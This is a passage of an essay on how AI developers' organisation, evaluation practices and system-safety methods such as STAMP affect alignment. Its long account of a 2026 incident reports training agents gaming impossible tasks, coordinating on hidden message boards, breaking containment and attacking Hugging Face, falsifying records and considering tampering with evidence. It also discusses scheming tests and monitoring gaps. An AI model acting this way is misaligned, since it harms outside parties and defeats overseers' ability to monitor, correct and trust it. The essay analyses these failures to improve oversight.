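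Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. His worry is understandable, since a team whose job is to argue that a model is safe will look for reasons to believe it. A developer could respond by having a second team argue that the model is unsafe, and stopping the training run unless the first team can answer. This would restore the usual burden of proof, but both teams would still work for a company with a deadline.

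### Rivals, relaxed rules and outside checks

If a single developer stops, it may only let someone less careful take the lead. OpenAI has made this argument. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a post by Altman and Greg Brockman, who want common limits because they think a company that holds back alone can lose ground. OpenAI also wants international standards, partly to solve such collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

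Amodei argues that a leading AI company can get others to follow its example. He writes that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice. He also wants legislation to slow all AI companies, with required risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

Pausing hurts a company more when a competitor is close behind. A commenter on *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* doubts that Elon Musk's xAI is that close, because a company near the lead would be unlikely to sell a large part of its computing power to Anthropic. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced, but one day's trading is weak evidence about the effects of a long halt.

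The argument about losing the lead also depends on the careful company producing a safer system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if the careful company reaches some dangerous capability first, and 40% if a careless one does. Giving up the lead then adds ten percentage points of risk. But if nobody knows how to make such a system safe, both figures might be 40%, and keeping the lead doesn't reduce the risk. A developer contradicts itself if it says that nobody can yet align such a system, but that it must build one first because it would do so more safely. It could still make the political argument that leading gives it more influence over laws and standards.

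Another objection is that companies can relax their rules when rivals don't follow them, as OpenAI's framework allows. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions prevent OpenAI from relaxing its rules secretly, but the company decides whether it has met them, and the minimum level of safeguards depends on the least careful developer with a capable model. A rival's release changes what OpenAI would lose by waiting and may mean that OpenAI's own release adds less to the total danger, but it gives no new reason to think OpenAI's model is safe.

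Outsiders can also do little to check a voluntary delay. They cannot tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start pretraining in November, or how much progress would satisfy it in January. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2026), welcomed the earlier pauses but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

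The developers have responded by giving evaluators access to internal information and staff. METR has reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove material simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

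Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. It should still let outsiders learn much more about how OpenAI trains and monitors its models. To check a delay, evaluators would also need to see the training schedule from before the announcement, records of how the company used its chips afterward, and a written condition for resuming, dated before anyone knew whether the company would meet it.

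## How a developer's organization shapes its alignment research

Frontier developers do much of the world's alignment research themselves. They decide who works on it, how many chips those people can use, when they must finish and what they may publish. The dispute over unsolved science and operational failure therefore separates two problems that developers fund from the same budget. Amodei combines them when he writes that keeping control of a model depends on how carefully people train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back. Looking inside a model is a scientific ability, but a company's ability to do it depends partly on how much the company has spent on developing or acquiring that ability.

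### Computing power and staff

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. OpenAI gave it four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date. The team needed a lot of computing power because it experimented on large models. In one study, it used a small model to supervise a much larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves.

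The promise was smaller than it sounded, since it covered a fixed amount of computing power, spread over four years, while the company kept buying more. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of what it has today will be about 0.25% of its total in four years. Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to its share, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

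Fortune relied on unnamed sources, but Leike had made a similar complaint under his own name when he resigned that month. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he later came to think alignment looked increasingly solvable.

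Nobody knows what the team would have found with its full share, and it might have spent the chips on ideas that didn't work. But the shortage came from managers giving the chips to other teams, not from a gap in alignment science. California's attorney general made a broader version of Leike's complaint when the state sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he made the unproven allegation that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

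In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Anthropic transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in 2026. Most came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). Mathur says the company is now transferring more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders.

Each transfer can help in two ways, because someone stops making models more capable and starts making them safer. It is less clear how much alignment research the transfers will produce, because the totals also include security work. An engineer who replaces outside software with in-house code, for example, may protect a model's weights without learning anything about its goals. After what happened at OpenAI, outsiders should also ask how many of these people will still be doing alignment research in a year, and how many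 chips they will have.

### Telling real solutions from false ones

More researchers will propose more solutions, and someone has to choose among them. Nate Soares argued in 2023 that no bureaucracy can choose reliably without a mature science of artificial minds. He was thinking mainly of regulators, but a developer's managers have to make the same choice.

Soares begins with a hopeful case in which the world has stopped making AI more capable and officials must decide who may go further. Several teams understand existing models well enough to predict their strange failures before anyone observes them. The teams can also hand-write small programs that do what parts of a trained network do, which nobody previously knew how to write. An official who can't follow the theories can still see that these teams have done something difficult, and can listen to the consensus among them. Soares isn't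 thrilled by this arrangement, but thinks a civilization could perhaps survive it.

He expects a much worse situation, in which one team points out that its AI rarely says anything offensive and another that its AI can't yet deceive people in tests. Someone else will propose having AIs solve alignment, or giving AIs incentives to report each other. These are promises and hunches with little theory behind them, so officials have no comparable demonstrations to judge them by.

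The officials will also be under pressure to approve something. The right answer may be that nobody understands enough to continue, but no applicant will propose that. The people most eager to continue have money and status, and an official who can't name the missing insight will find it hard to keep rejecting everyone's work as inadequate. Managers at a developer probably feel this pressure more strongly, because the applicants are their colleagues and the company's income depends on the next model.

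Soares's conclusion depends a good deal on the word "reliably". Experiments can expose some false solutions without a general theory of minds. For example, Anthropic's experiments led it to withdraw its first explanation of its models' break-ins, even though that explanation was the more comfortable one for a company that trains models.

In another example, OpenAI and Apollo Research in 2025 tested training meant to stop models from scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate). Covert actions fell about 30-fold, which a company could easily have announced as a solution. The researchers instead warned that the models' awareness of being tested might have affected the result, and that their findings depended on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning.

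Rivals and outside groups can check results too. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's evidence about its accidental grading of the chain of thought and mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

A company can measure how good its reviewers are by planting a known flaw in ten models, mixing them with sound ones, and asking a team to find the flawed ones. If the team approves four of the ten flawed models, managers know how far to trust its approval. The test doesn't require a theory of minds, but it measures only how well the team finds the kinds of flaw that people know how to plant.

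All these checks can reject a method that fails under conditions people can test. Soares replies that a method may work under all those conditions and still be wrong. Newtonian mechanics made very accurate predictions for centuries, yet anyone who used it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had decades to study that discrepancy, but a researcher who finds a small unexplained result two weeks before a release needs a manager who will let somebody follow it up.

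Soares is right that a company without a mature theory can't certify an alignment solution for very capable systems. It can still reject many false solutions, and how many it rejects depends on its habits.

### Standards of evidence

Navaie (2026) proposes a code for research habits in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, and they report its average performance. Alignment researchers have to show that a system won't do something even when provoked, so a single failure may matter more than the average. Most of the field would consider a 99.9% success rate excellent, but researchers making a safety claim also have to account for the other 0.1% of cases.

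Navaie read ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger survey. Nine substantively discussed limitations or remaining risks, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attack on its central claim. With so few papers, the 95% confidence interval for the share citing any such check runs from 0 to about 28%. Navaie also scored the papers alone. A survey of at least 30 papers, with a second reader, is in progress.

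An author can admit a paper's limitations in an afternoon, but independently verifying its results takes another team weeks. Researchers mostly get credit for new findings, so few teams have a reason to verify someone else's unless an employer or funder pays for the work.

The code has eight principles, one of which requires independent verification, and four levels of disclosure. The levels let a company keep dangerous or commercially sensitive details from the public while still showing them to some of the people who might check its claims. Navaie offers the code as a way to make safety claims easier to inspect and dispute, not to certify that an AI system is safe. If only one developer adopted it, that developer would be at a disadvantage against less careful rivals, which Navaie treats as a coordination problem for institutions to solve.

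### What outside evaluators may see and publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a protection against blind spots. Until recently, outside assessors often saw only a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test at that stage could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, which assessors can't learn about by questioning a model.

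The agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November let outsiders work on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced them, and Mowshowitz compares the terms:

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months and two public reports, which may explain how redactions limit the conclusions |
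| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitors, still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly a service to OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

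Publication rules determine which results other researchers can learn from. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that it had the final say on which outside findings appeared in its system cards. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

Apollo Research's terms are better because they include "meta-transparency" rights to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Readers can then tell which questions Apollo answered and which it could not investigate. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI also suggests that a collaboration can produce unwelcome results. They found that as reinforcement learning proceeds, models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over what users or OpenAI's leaders want.

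According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one of the principles OpenAI published in September gives the company time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. The delay is sensible for a security hole, which criminals could use. It is riskier for misaligned behaviour, because the company might train away the visible symptom in the meantime. The assessor would then report the problem as fixed when nobody knew whether the cause was gone.

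Critics complain mostly about access. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. She values interviews because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

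Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what its assessors investigate. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired also object that auditors' access falls short of what Altman pledged. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI said it fired them over improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls seeing auditors negotiate over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised them in full. Losing their jobs may have led the researchers to judge OpenAI harshly, but the published terms support their complaint. Whether or not the firings were justified, they give other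 employees a reason to be cautious with an assessor.

### Automated alignment research

The Superalignment team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI about as good at the work as a person, and run many copies of it. Developers now use AI for a good deal of their research. The Associated Press reports that METR thinks this is much of the reason Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year ago.

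METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, which have a clear measure of success. Capability research has many of these, such as making a program run faster or raising a benchmark score. Alignment research has fewer, because nobody can score a model's honesty in untested situations. AI may therefore speed up capability research more than alignment research. Soares expects a similar imbalance because he thinks a researcher who works out how a model thinks will notice ways to make it more efficient before learning how to control what it pursues.

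Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers used ten target failures and compared the AI researchers with 28 people. Fixed targets give alignment research a clear measure of success, which it usually lacks. They also limit what such comparisons can establish, because an AI that deals quickly with ten known failures may be no better than people at noticing a new one.

Some of the work may also be hard to speed up at all. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* argues that aligning a superintelligence may require 10 to 30 years of thinking that a company can't divide among many researchers. Suppose a ten-year research programme includes four years of this kind of thinking. If AI makes the other six years of work ten times faster, the programme still takes 4.6 years.

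The essay describes Anthropic's research culture as "sort of allergic to philosophy". It acknowledges that this attitude arose because many long theoretical arguments in AI were wrong, while simple methods with more computing power worked. But a company that prefers quick experiments will tend to hire and promote people who are good at them. The essay also raises the concern that language models draw their users toward problems the models can solve.

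Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee speaking for himself, replied that nobody has to align an unlimited superintelligence immediately. Moderately capable AI might help align a slightly stronger system, and people would need to continue only until the immediate danger had ended, when they could take more time. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, also of Anthropic, agreed that a 15% chance of needing a pause of ten years or more would matter to the company's strategy, but put the chance at about 5%. He later put it at 2 to 5%, and said the chance that the problem will take at least some years of such research could be much higher. These numbers are guesses, and a company's staff may find low ones easier to believe. They still affect what the company does, because a culture built around experiments that take weeks suits a world in which, as Hatfield-Dodds expects, a long pause isn't needed.

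Managers can influence which kind of research benefits first from a new model. Mathur reports that Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve its successors, but that safety, security and alignment work is exempt from the wait once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Suppose that clearance is immediate, a new model doubles the pace of all research, and the next one arrives after 60 days. In those 60 days, alignment researchers would do work that previously took 120 days, and capability researchers would do work that previously took 106 (14 plus twice 46). With a 60-day wait, the capability figure would fall to 60.

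People also need time to check what the AI produces. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, so they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, as quoted in Mother Jones. A longer visit would have let people read more of the records themselves, and OpenAI could have allowed one without any advance in alignment science.

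### Effects on discovery and on belief

Managers cannot ensure that research produces a breakthrough. OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years to work out how to align superintelligent AI, but the deadline did not affect whether that was possible in the time. An organization has more influence over how many ideas its researchers try and which of those ideas its leaders believe.

As a hypothetical example, suppose researchers propose 100 alignment methods, of which five are sound. Internal reviewers approve 90% of the sound methods and 20% of the unsound ones, or about 4.5 sound methods and 19 unsound ones. A leader who trusts an approved method will then be right only 19% of the time. If independent teams also look for flaws in the results and reduce the approval rate for unsound methods to 2%, the leader will be right 70% of the time, without any new scientific discovery. With twice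 the staff and chips, researchers might propose 200 methods, ten of them sound, but without better review, leaders would also receive twice as many unsound methods that reviewers had approved.

Alignment science also affects how the organization works. A theory that predicted a model's failures would make reviewers' work much easier and let managers rely less on a team's reputation or confidence. Companies without such a theory need good judgement more, even though they have less to base it on.

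If the unsolved-science view is right about the next few years, there may be no sound methods among the 100. Better review cannot change that, but it would reduce the number of false methods that pass from 20 to two. A company whose reviewers had rejected almost everything would find it harder to convince itself that it was ready to train.

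## Safety as a property of the whole system

System safety engineers treat safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and organizations that build and run it. After an accident, they ask why nothing in that system prevented it, rather than classing it as a failure of knowledge or a failure of discipline. On this view, a company that can't tell a sound alignment method from a false one has the same general kind of fault as a company that ignores its reviewers. In both, the people who must control a hazard lack something they need to do so.

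### Reliability and safety

A part is reliable if it consistently meets its specification. A system is safe if it does not cause losses that people consider unacceptable, such as deaths. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws seven lessons for AI from the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

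The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999 shows why reliable parts are not enough to make a system safe. The lander sent no data during its descent, so investigators could identify only the most probable cause. In their account, the lander unfolded its legs about 1,500 metres above the surface, and the jolt could trigger a brief false signal in the sensor on each leg that detected the ground. The software stored that signal. When it began to use the sensors at about 40 metres, it treated the stored signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

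Leveson uses the case as an example of an accident in which no part broke. The engineers knew that the sensors could produce false signals. The requirements prohibited the software from using the sensors until the lander was near the ground but did not mention false signals, so the programmers did not make it discard the earlier readings. The engines shut down correctly in response to the software's command, so more reliable engines would not have prevented the accident.

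A common railway device is safe even when it is unreliable. A battery sends a weak current through the rails of one section of track to a switch that holds a signal at green. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the current, so the signal turns red. The signal also turns red if the battery dies or a wire breaks. If these failures happened every week, they would delay many trains without causing a collision. The device can still fail dangerously if rust or crushed leaves insulate the wheels from the rails and leave the signal green.

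This design works because a stopped train is usually safe. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state. AI developers have something like the red signal only while a model runs on their own computers.

### Leveson's STAMP model

Investigators often explain an accident as a chain of events. Leveson objects that they tend to follow the chain back to a technical fault or an operator's mistake and overlook the wider causes. Her alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), explains an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. An analyst works through four ideas in order:

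| Idea | Meaning | Mars Polar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An outcome that people consider unacceptable | The lander breaks up on impact |
| Hazard | A state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough | The engines stop while the lander is still in the air |
| Safety constraint | A rule that keeps the system out of that state | The engines must keep running until touchdown |
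| Control structure | The levels of people, machines and organizations that enforce the constraints | Software controls the engines, engineers control the software, and managers control the engineers' time and budget |

Leveson defines a hazard as a state that the system should never be in, so that designers concentrate on things they can change. They can control when the engines stop, for example, but not the weather on Mars. Dobbe explains that physical barriers, regulations and a workplace habit of reporting problems can all enforce safety constraints.

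Each level of the control structure sends instructions to the level below and receives information back. Anyone or anything that gives the instructions is a controller, and needs four things:

- A goal, which includes the constraints it has to enforce.
- A means to act on whatever it controls.
- Feedback about the state of what it controls.
- An adequate model of what it controls, so that it can interpret the feedback and predict the effect of its actions.

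Leveson argues that accidents often happen when a controller's model does not match reality. The lander's software could control the engines, but it received a false signal, and its model had no way to represent that a signal was false. At 40 metres, its stored data indicated that the lander was on the ground. The engineers one level up also had a wrong model of how the software worked, and they got no feedback to correct it because they didn't test the landing software with the lander in its flight configuration.

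STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding such problems before an accident. The analyst defines the losses, hazards and constraints, draws the control structure, and examines each instruction a controller can give. For example, an order to stop an AI test could go wrong in four ways. The controller might fail to give it when agents are escaping, give it in a way that causes harm (for instance, by switching off the monitors as well as the test), or give it too late. Or people might restart the test too soon, before they have found the cause.

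Finally, the analyst asks why a controller might make each of these mistakes. Perhaps the staff never received the warning, or received it and misunderstood it. The analyst doesn't need to know how often each part fails, which is useful for a new system with no history of failures.

### Missing knowledge and poor discipline in one structure

An AI developer is a controller, and the model it trains is one of the things it has to control. Gaps in alignment science mainly affect how well the developer understands the model and how reliable its feedback is, since test results and the model's written reasoning can both mislead. Poor discipline mainly affects the developer's goals, actions and communication. For example, managers may put a release date ahead of a safety limit, or a warning may never reach anyone with the authority to stop a training run.

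The division isn't exact. A developer may fail to switch on a working monitor, which is poor discipline. But if the monitor reads reasoning that no longer reveals what the model is doing, careful operation won't restore the feedback. To tell the two cases apart, investigators can ask whether anyone at the time had the knowledge or instrument that the controller lacked. Goals can also be defective for scientific reasons, because nobody can fully specify what an autonomous general-purpose AI should do.

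Analysing both kinds of defect together helps because a change in one part of the system can compensate for a weakness in another. In fog, a careful driver slows down enough to stop within the distance he can see, so his safe speed depends on how thick the fog is. Similarly, how much freedom a developer can safely give a model depends on how well the developer understands it. The unsolved-science view is right that caution does not improve this understanding, but developers can still choose how much to rely on it, as the operational view holds.

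### The Hugging Face incident

In May 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving messages for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software. One agent asked others to upload a file it needed for its task, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access.

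A month later, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and said there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' traffic caused an outage. OpenAI then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board or why it mattered.

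Agents were back on the internet the next day, and they soon set up new message boards. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

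Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym asks an agent to break into a program by using one particular flaw, but some of the flaws can't be used to break in. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they expected a scorer to read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

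Constraints failed at five levels:

| Level | Constraint | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model incentives | Training must not reward cheating or going out of bounds. | Some agents earned rewards for copying hidden answers or taking unauthorized control of software. |
| Test design | Agents must have a permitted way to finish. | Many tasks were impossible, and some agents could keep trying for days. |
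| Containment | Agents must not reach the internet or agents working on other tasks. | They shared a service that had previously unknown flaws. |
| Monitoring | Staff must learn quickly when agents cross a boundary. | OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of written reasoning on internal coding work, not on research tests. |
| Management | Someone must stop a dangerous test and keep it stopped until people understand the cause. | Staff let the June test continue, and OpenAI resumed testing in July without understanding the message board. |

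#### Failures with known remedies

OpenAI could have fixed much of this without advances in alignment science. It could have removed tasks that no model had ever solved, or let agents report impossible tasks without losing credit. Some of the necessary work is difficult, since even experts can't always tell whether a flaw can be exploited. The flaws in the shared service were also unknown until agents found them. But security engineers expect unknown flaws and use several independent barriers so that one flaw does not compromise the whole system.

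Monitoring existed but did not cover the work that needed it. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own judgement, made when it already knew what to look for.

The order to stop the test failed in three of the ways an STPA analyst would check for. Nobody gave the order on 27 June. OpenAI paused some tests in early July but restarted them too soon. It stopped the hacking test on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

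Leveson's approach is to ask why the advice from the staff on call in June seemed reasonable to them, rather than to blame them for it. They had found agents hacking during a hacking test, which may not have looked alarming. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents, and it is now deciding which behaviours staff must escalate and who may stop a run. Kroll and colleagues argue that allowing people to raise a concern is not enough to prevent an accident, because the organization must also agree beforehand that the concern will be decisive. By that argument, a clear rule would probably have helped more than having more anxious staff on call.

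In July, the agents had internet access for more than 11 days before OpenAI stopped the hacking test. In September, OpenAI's new monitoring detected another research model's escape to the internet within minutes.

#### Failures that were partly scientific

OpenAI had clearly instructed its agents to use only the specified flaw, but training had not made them comply. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

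More careful staff could have found and repaired more of the exercises that rewarded cheating. But they would still have had to decide which shortcuts to punish, and OpenAI notes that developers sometimes want a clever shortcut. They also had no theory that would have predicted how far the bad habits would spread. OpenAI believes that agents learned to use improvised message boards partly because it had trained them to collaborate through an official tool. That explanation is plausible, but OpenAI reached it after the incident, too late to help prevent it.

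OpenAI also found that a model attacked systems outside its task less than 1% as often when it worked with the software and instructions that customers use. These preliminary results suggest that measures much easier than solving alignment could have greatly reduced the danger. They do not show how the model would behave in a situation that neither the instructions nor the tests anticipated.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports OpenAI's conclusion that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The analysis by level supports this conclusion, because better containment would have protected Hugging Face from misaligned agents, and aligned agents would not have exploited the flaws in the shared service.

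### Feedback to people outside the company

Boards, regulators and the public also try to control AI developers, so they are part of the control structure along with a company's managers, and they need feedback too. After the July incident, much of that feedback came from OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, and the agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards had worked and whether the planned repairs would be effective. The company could also remove non-public information, although the investigators say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report.

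The outside evidence is therefore strongest on what the agents did. For the failures in training, monitoring and management, readers mostly have to rely on OpenAI's account. That account is detailed and often unflattering, but OpenAI's own employees wrote it.

Governments could improve this feedback without waiting for better science. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs caused a model's misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A commenter on the investigation's LessWrong page wants access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggests that lawmakers consider requiring it after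 serious incidents.

Even if the law required full access, the feedback would have another weakness. The investigators read about 1,300 records of the attackers' work with help from AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose record it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. In about 7% of the records, agents had also falsified some of their own actions, though the cases the investigators found were small experiments.

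If the number of incidents keeps growing faster than people can review them, investigators will need AI systems whose reports they can trust, and building such systems is a problem for alignment research.

### Applications to other AI systems

Dobbe applies the four needs of a controller to a scandal in the Netherlands, where the government wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare-benefit fraud. The consequences included debt, lost homes and suicides. Officials had based decisions partly on a system that used illegitimate data to classify families by risk, and nobody had accounted for the effects of a false accusation in its design. Dobbe argues that a designer who had modelled those effects would have seen the need for safeguards such as a proper appeal. The knowledge was available, so this was mainly an operational failure, and the method works well for diagnosing it.

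His summary of Leveson's work on software gives more support to the unsolved-science view. Leveson traces nearly all serious software accidents over a twenty-year period to flawed requirements, not coding errors, and thinks the worst problems arise when nobody understands what the software should do. Developers of general-purpose AI are in much the same position. However, her claim that removing implementation errors does little for safety may not apply to AI training, where a coding error can change what a model learns to pursue, as the reversed reward did in OpenAI's 2019 experiment.

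Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticizes the *International AI Safety Report* for relying on a technical understanding of safety, but welcomes its brief acknowledgement of system safety. Other researchers have started to apply STPA to frontier models. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Mylius examined a published sketch of a safety case for AI control, meaning measures that limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. He listed the control actions that could be unsafe and found possible causes that a less structured analysis might miss. He proposes using STPA to check the coverage of existing safeguards, such as capability thresholds and emergency procedures. His study supports the claim that STPA finds more potential problems, but he tested it only on paper, so the study can't show how many accidents a company would prevent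 by fixing them.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses the same framework to trace how AI's characteristics could cause people to lose control of it. In STAMP, "loss of control" is broader than in most discussions of AI catastrophe and covers any failure to enforce a safety constraint, from a leaked database to a model that nobody can shut down. One analysis can therefore cover both kinds of failure, but a loss of control in this sense doesn't show that a catastrophe is close.

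Kroll and colleagues treat alignment as a property of a component. In their view, good results on alignment tests are necessary but do not show that the system around the model is safe. They say investigators of the Chernobyl accident found no specific component failure, and that the accident came from interactions between parts that worked as their designers had imagined. Similarly, an aligned model could contribute to a disaster if a careless company gave it the wrong data or authority.

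But a capable AI, unlike most components, can work against the people controlling it. At least 20% of the agents in the July records expressed clear interest in tampering with evidence of what they had done. Engineers have extended STPA to computer security, where human attackers also try to deceive defenders, so the method can represent an opponent. Defenders still need to predict what that opponent can do, which becomes harder as models become more capable than their overseers.

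### What the method cannot supply

It is fairer to judge STAMP by what analysts find before an accident than by what they find afterward. After an accident, they can almost always find an unenforced constraint that would have prevented it, so the method can seem to explain everything while predicting little. In May 2026, without knowing how the July attack would unfold, someone at OpenAI could have written down that agents working on separate tasks must not communicate, and asked who would find out if they did. It could have been the internal team that saw the messages in May, if anyone had arranged for that team to report what it saw to the people responsible for stopping the tests.

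A gap is harder to fill when nobody has the missing knowledge. The Mars engineers already understood their sensors, so they could have fixed the software with a small change that discarded early readings. An analyst of a very capable AI might correctly write that its developer cannot predict how the model will behave once it can evade every monitor, but identifying that gap would not enable the developer to make the prediction.

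Dobbe calls it naive to expect these strategies to transfer easily to AI, because the flexibility of AI systems makes them hard to model adequately. He adds that the analysis could help people decide whether to use an AI system at all. Leveson is more optimistic about complex technology than Charles Perrow, who thinks some of it will inevitably produce accidents, but her optimism depends on controllers having an adequate model of what they control.

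System safety comes close to solving incidents like the one in July. It helps developers find several failures they already know how to repair, and they can start without settling whether the main cause was scientific or operational. If a model could defeat those repairs, system safety would help developers describe the problem better but wouldn't solve it.

A clearer statement of the problem can change what a developer does, because it shows which safeguards rely on the same missing knowledge. Suppose a developer's alignment tests, monitor and incident team all rely on reading the model's chain of thought. If the next model stops writing informative reasoning, all three safeguards will weaken together. Cutting off the model's network access could still work, because it doesn't depend on reading the model's reasoning. If the model is capable enough to get around that barrier too, the developer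 can only leave it switched off or not train it.

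## The case for giving up a technology that cannot be run safely

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will eventually have a serious accident even if the people who design and run them do their jobs well. He thought people should give up such a technology if an accident could be catastrophic and they can manage without it. He recommended shutting down nuclear power on these grounds, although he did not think its engineers lacked any particular piece of science.

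### Complexity and coupling at Three Mile Island

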